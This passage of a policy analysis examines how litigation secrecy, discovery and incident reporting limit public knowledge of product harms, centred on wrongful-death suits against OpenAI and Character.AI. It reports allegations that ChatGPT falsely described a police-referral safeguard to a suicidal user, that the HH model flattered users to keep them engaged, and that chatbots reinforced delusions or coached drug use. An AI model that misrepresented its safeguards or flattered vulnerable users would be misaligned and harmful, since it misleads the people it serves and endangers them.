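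In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's ruling. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), the court held that she had not made a "clear and indisputable error". That standard is hard for the losing side to meet, so the decision doesn't mean that the appeals court would have ruled as she did.

The business groups have a reasonable point about ordinary legal advice. Lawyers often warn employees not to write "this is negligence" when they are only guessing, and a company might stop asking for such advice if it feared the advice could be disclosed. But the California state court's reasoning also lets a lawyer confidentially advise a company not to do a study at all. Plaintiffs who point out that the study is missing still can't read the advice that may explain why.

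Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve documents that might be relevant. Federal courts can punish a company that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic files. If the company meant to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell the jury to assume the files were damaging, or even decide the case against the company. The duty doesn't require a company to create records, and it usually begins too late to save files that the company routinely deleted before anyone complained. An AI developer that kept its agents' logs for 30 days could lose the best evidence of a failure that took three months to notice.

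Courts occasionally make up for a company's missing records. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), people living near a Missouri chemical plant blamed it for their illnesses but could not show which chemicals they had breathed or how much. The plant had not recorded its toxic spills and had broken an agreement with the state to install monitors. According to Wagner, the appeals court accepted weaker proof of causation, reasoning that the company had made better proof impossible. Critics accused the court of abandoning rational analysis. The ruling removes the reward for keeping no records, but it risks blaming a company for illnesses it didn't cause.

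Regulators can require records before anyone is hurt. SB 53 lets a developer remove sensitive material from the safety documents it publishes, but requires it to keep the full versions for five years. SB 53 doesn't specify which logs of a model's behavior the developer must keep. Record-keeping rules also need enforcement. The chemicals law required manufacturers to record alleged harmful effects of their products but set no deadline, and by 1997 Wagner could find published rulings on violations in only one case.

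### Disclosing: the price of a candid report

A company that reports a danger to a regulator may give future plaintiffs evidence against it. American courts usually exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but a plaintiff can generally use the defendant's own statements. Federal evidence rules don't let a plaintiff use a later design change to prove that the earlier design was defective, because otherwise companies might put off making products safer. Most courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the change, so fixing a fault is often less legally risky for a company than explaining what caused it.

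Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of admitting mistakes by keeping reports out of court while leaving the facts available. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to patient-safety organizations without plaintiffs being able to obtain them. Plaintiffs can still get the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can investigate and sue. Similarly, plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, but they can question witnesses and have experts examine the wreckage. Lawmakers can also limit the regulator's penalties, as aviation regulators do for pilots who report their mistakes.

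The most generous offer governments could make to companies is immunity from lawsuits. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on AI agents, Haykel (2025) describes offering it in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. In principle, a company that no longer feared lawsuits could be fully open about its practices, and auditors could find problems before they hurt anyone. Haykel treats immunity as one of three approaches that policymakers might combine, along with ordinary liability and a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault.

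The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals, such as doctors, use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the products work and how they are known to fail.

The main objection to immunity is that it removes discovery along with damages. In the GM ignition switch case, for example, if GM had earned immunity by reporting the airbag failures early, the Meltons would have had no case and no reason to hire the expert who compared the two switches. An auditor might have made the same comparison, but only if the audit covered the switch and somebody doubted the part number.

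A law could withdraw the immunity from any company that hid something, but someone would have to prove that it had, and the proof would probably be in the company's files. Plaintiffs or officials would therefore still need some power to demand documents. Protecting only the report loses much less information and still removes a reason for companies to stay silent, although a company that mainly fears the lawsuit its report might prompt could remain reluctant.

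Wagner's proposal also offers immunity, but only to a company that tests its product comprehensively and finds it safe. That would reward companies for investigating harms as well as disclosing them. The proposal would be difficult to apply to AI because there is no agreed set of tests that would show a general-purpose chatbot to be safe, whereas scientists broadly agree on how to screen a chemical for toxicity.

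### Publishing: sealed evidence

Under the federal rules, a judge should grant a protective order over evidence from discovery only for "good cause". Evidence filed with the court becomes part of a record that the law presumes to be open. A judge can seal that record too, but in most places only for a compelling reason.

In 2019 Reuters began publishing an investigation into secrecy in defective-product lawsuits. It examined some of the largest groups of these lawsuits that federal courts had handled together over 20 years. According to the part of the series that Claims Journal republished, judges had sealed information about public health and safety in 55 of these groups. The protective order specifically let the parties share evidence with regulators in only three of the 55. Plaintiffs' lawyers challenged the secrecy in 26, and judges refused to unseal the evidence in most of those.

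Reuters wrote that, in a handful of cases, defective products had killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people while courts kept information about the risks secret, sometimes for years. That figure doesn't measure how many people the secrecy harmed, because some were hurt before the lawsuits began and others might have used the product even if they had seen the evidence.

The history of Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, shows how hard it is to measure the effect of secrecy. The FDA gave the drug a boxed warning in 2009 after reports of hostility and suicidal thoughts. Thousands of users sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, which settled most of the cases for about $300 million. In 2014 two of the plaintiffs' experts asked the judge to unseal internal Pfizer documents and their own reports so that the FDA and the public could see them. She refused two days later in a brief order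 that did not discuss the substance of the request. In 2016 an FDA advisory panel narrowly voted to remove the boxed warning, and the agency did so.

Pfizer said that the FDA and the panel had all the scientific data, and that the experts' reports only interpreted it differently. One expert admitted that nobody could know whether the documents would have changed the vote. A panel member who had voted to remove the warning said the same about his own decision.

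Kathryn Tanksley, the Georgia judge in the GM ignition switch case, told Reuters that she had approved the protective order because both sides agreed to it. In *Secrecy by Stipulation*, Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2024) used software to search the dockets of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2012 for requests for "stipulated" protective orders, which both sides support. Judges granted about 96 percent of these requests. The researchers counted partial refusals as denials, so this figure may understate how willing the judges were. In injury cases and other torts, the denial rate was 3.6 percent.

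Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 of these requests, 54 percent had never refused one. In a random sample of 300 granted orders, only 32 percent mentioned good cause, and 17 percent gave a reason based on the facts of the case. In at least 78 percent, the judge had not changed the parties' proposed text.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that judges approve these orders without thinking. The parties might discuss a draft with the judge first, or ask only when they have a good reason. Engstrom and colleagues tested the first possibility by looking at cases with two requests. If judges were explaining how to fix rejected drafts, they should have refused a smaller share of requests in those cases, but they refused a larger share, 7.7 percent. Some judges were also following the law in their circuits, because two federal appeals courts treat the parties' agreement as enough to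 justify an order. The study leaves out state courts, and its data end in 2014, but Endo's *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (2020) found the same tendency towards secrecy in 100 proposed orders from January 2018.

Sealing is supposed to be much harder to get. *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026), an article on a legal research blog, describes a newer study by Nora Freeman Engstrom and others, based on more than two million federal cases. It suggests that judges may be less strict about sealing in practice than the rules require.

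Judges have a practical reason to allow protective orders. A Federal Judicial Center guide for judges (2012) explains that companies are often more willing to hand over documents that will not automatically become public. Without such an order, a company might contest every page, and a family with one lawyer might run out of money before seeing anything important. Protective orders therefore help plaintiffs obtain more documents while restricting what can be made public. This can benefit the plaintiff, but people still using the product have no say in it.

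### Settlements, arbitration and state secrecy laws

Settlements can keep facts secret for the same reason. Suppose a claim is worth $5 million in court, and publicity about the evidence would expose the company to another $20 million of claims. The company and the plaintiff both gain from any secret settlement between $5 million and $25 million. They can divide the $20 million because the other victims, who would lose it, aren't part of the negotiation. The early Firestone settlements may have followed this logic. Engstrom and colleagues add that some companies try to stop the plaintiff's lawyer from bringing similar cases, even though professional rules forbid this.

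Companies' terms of use often require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of to court. In arbitration, there is usually no public complaint, each side gets fewer documents from the other, and a decision in one case doesn't bind the next arbitrator. Many of these arbitration clauses also ban class actions, so customers can't combine small claims to pay for one large investigation. But the clauses generally bind only people who accepted them. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car hasn't agreed to its terms of use, and a court may refuse to hold a child to a contract.

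Some states limit secrecy about dangerous products. A Florida law from 1990 forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard", defined as something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. It also makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. Texas presumes that court records are open, and its rule can cover settlements and unfiled discovery documents that bear on public health or safety. These laws depend on somebody telling a judge about the hazard. When both sides want secrecy, that may not happen unless a journalist or another victim intervenes.

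### Secrecy in official reports

Incident reports can be just as hard for the public to see. Reports that Cal OES receives under SB 53 are confidential, and from 2027 the public will get only an anonymized annual summary.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A report might describe a flaw that attackers could exploit before the developer fixes it, and companies may write more candidly if competitors can't read their reports. These reasons weaken once the developer has fixed the flaw, but SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish the report even then.

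The GM case shows how this secrecy can make the cause of a harm harder to find. The Wisconsin trooper who connected the switch with the airbags had read other drivers' complaints on NHTSA's public website. An outsider who suspected that two AI incidents had the same cause could not search California's reports in the same way. A plaintiff could ask the developer for its copy of a report in discovery, since an exemption from public-records law doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to produce a document. But the plaintiff would first have to suspect that the report existed.

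Regulators face a similar problem with evidence from lawsuits. Victor Schwartz, a lawyer who has defended companies, told Reuters that a protective order can't block the government, because an agency can issue a subpoena. The Consumer Product Safety Commission subpoenaed records about the Yamaha Rhino and received a hard drive and 62 DVDs of material from years of litigation. David Friedman, a former NHTSA official, replied that agencies can't demand documents they don't know about. The commission had needed a tip from John Sand to learn about the Rhino records.

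### The narrowest gate for each channel

If a company has already studied a danger, secrecy is usually the main limit on what the public learns from a lawsuit. Discovery can uncover research that no regulator has seen, but both sides often have reasons to keep it secret, and judges seldom object. If the company has avoided studying an illness that is common or slow to develop, the lack of research is an even greater limit, because the plaintiffs may never have enough evidence to reach discovery.

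In pre-release testing, too, what we can learn about harms is limited more by what companies look for than by what they record or keep secret. SB 53 provides a way for large developers' findings to reach the public, but the developers design most of the tests, and the law covers only catastrophic risks.

Officials who rely on incident reports depend on the company to look for incidents and recognize them, while the main obstacle for the public is whether the reports are published. Employees can sometimes get around both obstacles, as Sattizahn did, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted for them.

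The simplest way to learn more from lawsuits would be to let plaintiffs show safety evidence to regulators even when a protective order keeps it from everyone else. The company's trade secrets would stay hidden from competitors, and an agency would no longer have to guess which documents to demand. NHTSA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked judges and lawyers to allow this in 2016, but their requests had no legal force and little effect. Members of Congress have proposed bills with the same aim since the early 1990s, but all of them had failed by early 2020. Business groups object that such a law would make litigation more expensive for companies that already report to regulators.

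## What the chatbot lawsuits have revealed

Most of what the public has learned from the chatbot lawsuits came from the phones and computers of the people who were hurt. Much less has come from the companies' files so far, so these suits are at an earlier stage than the GM or Vioxx cases were when internal documents emerged. What the suits have revealed can already be compared with what regulators and researchers found about the same products.

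### The cases to late 2026

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). She also said she was not yet prepared to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, ten months before the planned trial.

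The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. On November 6, two organizations that had worked on Garcia's case, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against the company. Five of these eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and three concern psychological harm to users who survived, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

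In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). She had not been using the chatbot, so warnings on her screen or a search of her phone could not have revealed the danger.

| Case | First death | Suit filed | Later step |
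|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | April 2025 | August 2025 | Coordination with 11 other cases, February 2026 |
| Adams estate | August 2025 | December 2025 | Coordination with the Raines' case, February 2026 |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Not a claim over one death | June 2026 | Return to state court, September 2026 |
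| Eight more states' suits against OpenAI | Not claims over one death | October 14, 2026 | Newly filed |

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court issued an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* that put twelve California cases on track to go before a single judge as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the Adams estate's executor opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until that judge was in place. In the meantime, nobody could file discovery motions, but the lawyers still had to discuss any outstanding requests. Coordination may save time later because twelve families won't have to fight separately over the same documents, but the Raines' case, the oldest of the twelve, had to wait for the rest.

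MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman did not appoint the plaintiffs' four lead lawyers and six-member steering committee until August, six months later. One federal suit, over two deaths, avoided the pause. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt it in April because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

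The range of alleged injuries has grown. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose sued in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "drug coach" (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026)). In October another couple sued over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy, alleging that the chatbot had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Like the invented heart-drug deaths, such a death would fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. As Sharkey hoped, lawsuits have brought forward kinds of harm that no official had listed in advance, though nobody has yet tested the claims.

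### One investigation or eight?

The states' suits rest on a different legal theory. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in the new complaints as false advertising. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim over tests of autonomous agents.

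Such a charge doesn't require proof of injury, so nine state courts could rule against OpenAI without resolving the Raines' question about causation.

The eight attorneys general who filed on the same day coordinated their filings and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The eight suits should therefore count for little more than one as evidence about ChatGPT. The private suits are not independent of each other either. Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other firms before October and filed four more that week. When an allegation recurs in these suits, the product may have a recurring fault, or the lawyers may be repeating allegations that have worked before.

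The states' power to demand OpenAI's records could change this. But Florida, which sued first, spent part of the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### What the families already had

A chat log is unusually good evidence of what a product did. Levine had to establish how a physician's assistant had given her an injection, and the Meltons needed an expert to work out why a car had stalled. The Raines could read what ChatGPT had written to their son and when. They made parts of that record public by filing their complaint, without waiting for a judge or a company to release anything.

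The logs can also show that a chatbot made false statements about itself. Joshua Enneking, who was 26, died by suicide in August 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his mother's lawyers allege that ChatGPT had told him that if he described imminent plans, someone would review the conversation and involve the police. They allege that he then described such plans and nobody came. OpenAI said that same month that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the log reads as the lawyers allege, ChatGPT described a safeguard that OpenAI did not have.

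Chat logs are weaker evidence of what caused a death. Charbel Habib's son Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The family's lawyers allege that the chatbot led Mathias to believe he was destined to suffer. They say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

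This account avoids the difficulty in the Raines' case, where OpenAI can point to suicidal thoughts that began years before Adam used ChatGPT. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied suicides in 27 states and found that 54 percent of the people who died had no known mental health condition. So an unexpected suicide is not by itself evidence that something new was responsible. The argument has to rest mostly on the content of the conversations, and a thoughtful teenager who was already in distress might have steered them himself.

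The public also sees only parts of the chat logs, because each complaint contains the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. OpenAI responded to the Raines by saying that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)), and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. There is a good reason to keep a dead boy's private messages out of the newspapers, but outsiders can't check the lawyers' excerpts or OpenAI's summary against the full transcripts.

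### What OpenAI knew

The Raines' suit had its quickest effect before OpenAI handed over any documents. On the day they filed it, Bloomberg Law reported, the company published a blog post about how ChatGPT deals with people in distress. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. That admission applies to the product in general, not only to Adam's case. A month later the company introduced parental controls. It may have been planning both steps already, but the timing suggests that the suit at least hurried them.

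Evidence about what the company knew earlier has come mostly from outside the lawsuits. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed ten months after the Raines' complaint, repeats the allegation that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. In support, it quotes a warning by OpenAI's safety researchers that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Both statements had been public since 2024, the first on social media and the second in a newspaper. This part of the complaint doesn't draw on any better evidence that plaintiffs may have obtained through discovery by then.

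The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam's death, in order to keep users engaged. This would turn their accusation of recklessness into one of intentional misconduct. The Raines relied on successive versions of OpenAI's policy documents, which can prove that the rules changed, but proving why would require messages and testimony from inside the company.

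Journalists have come closer to obtaining such evidence than the courts have. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a version of GPT-4o that staff called HH. A team inside OpenAI thought HH was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss the problem. But users in trials had liked HH, and the company released it on April 25, 2025, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said, in an account quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) for a while but had no specific test for it before release.

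This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI knew of a danger and released a model anyway, and it came from interviews and a company blog post. It can't help explain Adam's death, because he died two weeks before HH came out, but it could matter to people who were using ChatGPT in the last days of April.

The suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, follow the same order. Seven sets of plaintiffs sued in April 2026, 78 days after the attack. They allege that OpenAI was negligent because it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police (Michigan Public (2026)). OpenAI had already confirmed in February, after press reports, that it had banned the account the previous June and decided against alerting the authorities. The plaintiffs therefore began with evidence of what the company knew, which is the hardest thing to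 establish in most cases. In a suit over a different shooting, at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, though a court could still decide that the company owed the victims no duty.

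Paul Hebert, a user who sued in May 2026, alleges that he sent OpenAI four notifications about suicide in 2025 and received no response, according to Tech Observer. OpenAI's records could quickly show whether this is true. An incident-reporting law that covered injuries of this kind would also make companies check places like their customer-service inboxes.

The largest known release of chat logs through discovery came in a copyright lawsuit. News publishers are suing OpenAI, and a magistrate judge ordered it to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024 (Anderson Kill, *Special Edition*, 2025). The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. Experts on suicide could use such a sample to count dangerous answers. If one conversation in 100,000 went badly wrong, they would expect to find about 200 examples, enough to look for patterns.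 But the lawyers in the copyright case have no reason to look for dangerous answers, and anonymized logs can't show what happened to the users afterwards.

### What the Character.AI settlement closed off

Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and several other families at the same time, on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. Conway's ruling is one trial judge's view at an early stage, and no appeals court will review it in this case, so other judges can disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. National Law Review notes that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. A court that accepted this description could dismiss the strict liability claims.

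The settlement also ended the inquiry into Google. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, Conway had found sufficient allegations that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the harms. A trial would have had to establish what Google's staff knew when they worked with the start-up.

The settlement may still have been a good one for the families, who had lost children and faced years of appeals. Garcia's suit, along with similar suits and pressure from regulators, had also helped push Character.AI to bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Weil would count that as a success for liability, even though the public never learned what the company's own research had found. Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the settlement became public, so some of the same evidence may still come out.

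### Earlier warnings from other channels

There were signs that chatbots might endanger vulnerable people before any of the suits were filed. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a "virtual friend" app, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had read press reports and tried the app itself, and found that Replika did not check users' ages, gave children unsuitable replies and could increase the risks to emotionally fragile people. The order came a year before Sewell died and twenty months before his mother sued. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on another app. That August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a medical journal that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

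By the end of 2023, an official, a journalist and a psychiatrist had each described a version of the danger. The Italian regulator acted quickly because European privacy law let it intervene over the lack of an age check, without proving that anyone had been injured. But its order applied to one app in one country, and it didn't fine the company €5 million until 2025. The regulator had not measured how many people Replika harmed, and nothing obliged American companies to take notice.

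In March 2025, three weeks before Adam died, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or different voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers had not assigned how much anyone used it, so lonely people may just have used it more. Still, a pre-release trial like this could have raised the question of dependence before GPT-4o reached hundreds of millions of users.

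On September 11, 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could include internal research that plaintiffs might wait years to see, but the FTC can be slow to publish its findings. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

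In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots, those capable of meeting a user's social needs. Since January 2026, companies that run them must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and must refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report the number of referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. People injured by a violation can sue.

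The referral count will be easy to misread because one person could account for many referrals. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The law also doesn't require companies to report how many people use the chatbot or what happened to the people it referred, so the counts are no better than incident reports for ranking companies. A company with a general-purpose assistant might also argue that the law doesn't cover it because it doesn't run a companion chatbot.

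### How often chatbots do harm

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These figures include both people who brought a crisis to ChatGPT and people who had one while using it. In surveys, about 5 percent of American adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so even a harmless chatbot with this many users would have many such conversations. If the method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The method would also miss people who never stated their intentions.

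OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9 percent by the estimate of 1.2 million would not give the number of people who receive a bad answer each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. A bad answer also doesn't always lead to an injury.

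Altman estimated 1,500 deaths a week by taking the world's total of about 15,000 suicides a week and assuming that a tenth of those people had been talking to ChatGPT, since about a tenth of the world uses it. The estimate therefore reflects only how popular ChatGPT is.

The same arithmetic explains why the number of lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT causes more suicides than it prevents. At the world's average suicide rate, more than 70,000 of its users would die by suicide each year. If the chatbot raised their risk by 1 percent, it would be responsible for about 700 additional deaths a year, far more than the number of suits described here. If it lowered the overall risk by 1 percent, because it persuaded many people to get help and harmed a smaller number, there would be about 700 fewer deaths a year. The families of the people it harmed could still sue, with chat logs as evidence.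 The complaints might read much the same in both cases, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

Health researchers have begun to look for the effect directly. In early 2026, a team at Aarhus University published a search of the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients. It found 38 patients whose chatbot use had possibly harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions, and some who seemed to have benefited. These counts don't give a rate of harm either, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the real number harmed could be much higher, and because the researchers could not tell whether a delusion would have worsened anyway.

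A survey of about 21,000 American adults, published in January 2026, found that people who used generative AI every day had roughly 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey can't show whether using AI makes people depressed or depressed people turn to AI.

A randomized trial of two versions of a chatbot would avoid this problem, but it would have to be large. Suppose that consenting adults whose conversations show signs of a crisis get either the present safeguards or stronger ones, such as an early offer to connect them with a counsellor. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of each group that have a suicide attempt within a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent level, each group needs about

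*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If 5 percent would attempt suicide under the present safeguards and the stronger ones cut this to 4.5 percent, *n* is about 28,000. By OpenAI's estimate, more than twenty times as many people as both groups would need have such conversations every week.

The trial would measure the effect of changing the safeguards, which isn't quite the same as the effect of having ChatGPT at all. To measure that, researchers could use abrupt changes that users did not choose, such as Character.AI's exclusion of minors or OpenAI's release and withdrawal of HH. If emergency visits among heavy users rose when a company released a more flattering model and fell when the company withdrew it, while visits among other people stayed level, the model would be the most likely explanation. Because HH was available for only a few days, researchers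 could probably detect only a large effect.

OpenAI already had most of what it needed for such a study. Its trials of HH were A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. These tests measured whether people liked the new version. To find out whether it was good for them, OpenAI would have needed their consent and their medical records, and the records are much harder to get.

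### The social media cases as a preview

The suits against social media companies are about three years ahead of those against OpenAI. Many of the claims are similar, and the Social Media Victims Law Center brings both kinds of suit. Thousands of families, school districts and states have accused Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of designing products that harm children's mental health.

| Step | Date | Time since the first of these suits |
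|---|---|---|
| First suits in the coordinated California cases | 2022 | |
| Ruling on whether the claims were legally valid | October 2023 | Over 1 year |
| Major release of internal research in court filings | November 2025 | Over 3 years |
| First jury verdict in the California cases | March 2026 | Nearly 4 years |
| Meta's settlement with state attorneys general | August 2026 | About 4 years |

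In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product liability claims in *Social Media Cases* (2023) but let the families continue suing for negligence. Meta therefore had to answer questions about how much care it had taken.

Two years later, in November 2025, a brief made public in the parallel federal cases described some of Meta's internal research. In Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says it did so because the method was flawed. According to the plaintiffs, Meta privately blamed the result on negative press coverage of the company, while some of its staff thought the finding was sound.

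Before the public learned of Project Mercury, it already had evidence that leaving Facebook might make people happier. In a larger randomized experiment, published in 2020 by economists at Stanford and New York University, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported a small improvement in well-being. The litigation revealed that Meta had found similar evidence itself and then stopped the research. Outside researchers could not have discovered this, but the public learned it only after three years of litigation, five years after Meta's study.

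Early in 2026, juries began hearing the cases that Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Mass Tort Cases to Highlight 2026 Trial Schedule* (2025) had previewed. They are bellwethers, a few cases that the court tries first so that both sides can judge what the rest are worth. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their products since childhood. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The verdict established that most or all of the twelve jurors thought the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her suffering, but not how many other users the companies had harmed.

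In September, before the next round of trials, social media companies and the plaintiffs argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). The dispute was about specific causation, which means whether the platforms harmed these particular teenagers. Families who sue OpenAI can expect similar arguments. A chatbot company stores the user's most private thoughts and can search them for other reasons the user might have been unhappy, as OpenAI has already done for its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. That prospect may deter some families from suing.

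If the ChatGPT cases keep the same pace, internal research will reach the public around the end of 2028 and a jury will decide the first case in 2029. They might go faster, because the lawyers have already argued many of the same issues and chat logs are easier to search than records of years of scrolling. Even then, the evidence will be about GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it could still show how the company decides what is safe enough to release.

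Claims over harm spread across many people have fared worse in court than claims over injuries to individuals. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). A school district can see a change across thousands of pupils that no single family could detect, but under this ruling it can't use those claims to make the companies explain the change.

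## Rare catastrophes and near misses

A family that sues over a death linked to a chatbot may wait years for an outcome, but it has an injury, a product to blame, a defendant that can pay and a court to hear the case. After an AI catastrophe, some or all of these could be missing.

Suppose an AI model helps someone make a virus that kills a million people. Nobody could sue before the virus was released, because nobody would have been injured yet. Afterwards, investigators would have to trace the virus to its maker, and the maker's knowledge to a particular model. That person may have used several models and deleted the conversations. Even if the investigators succeeded, the developer could not pay the damages. At $10 million a death, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, they would total $10 trillion. The worst catastrophes might also leave no working courts. Lawsuits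 over smaller injuries can show that a developer is careless, but they provide little evidence about the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

### Ten quiet years

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. Suppose the chance of one is *p* in any year, and that the years are independent. As in a drug trial where nobody is harmed, the chance of *n* quiet years is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. For ten years, that gives

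- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 if the yearly chance is 1 percent
- 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990 if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent

So a quiet decade is likely in both worlds, although the first is ten times as dangerous as the second. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the more dangerous one a 48 percent chance after ten quiet years. Lowering that to 5 percent would take about 325 quiet years. By the 95 percent test used for those trials, ten quiet years rule out only yearly chances of a catastrophe above about 26 percent. Developers also keep replacing their models, so a long record would mostly cover systems that nobody uses any more.

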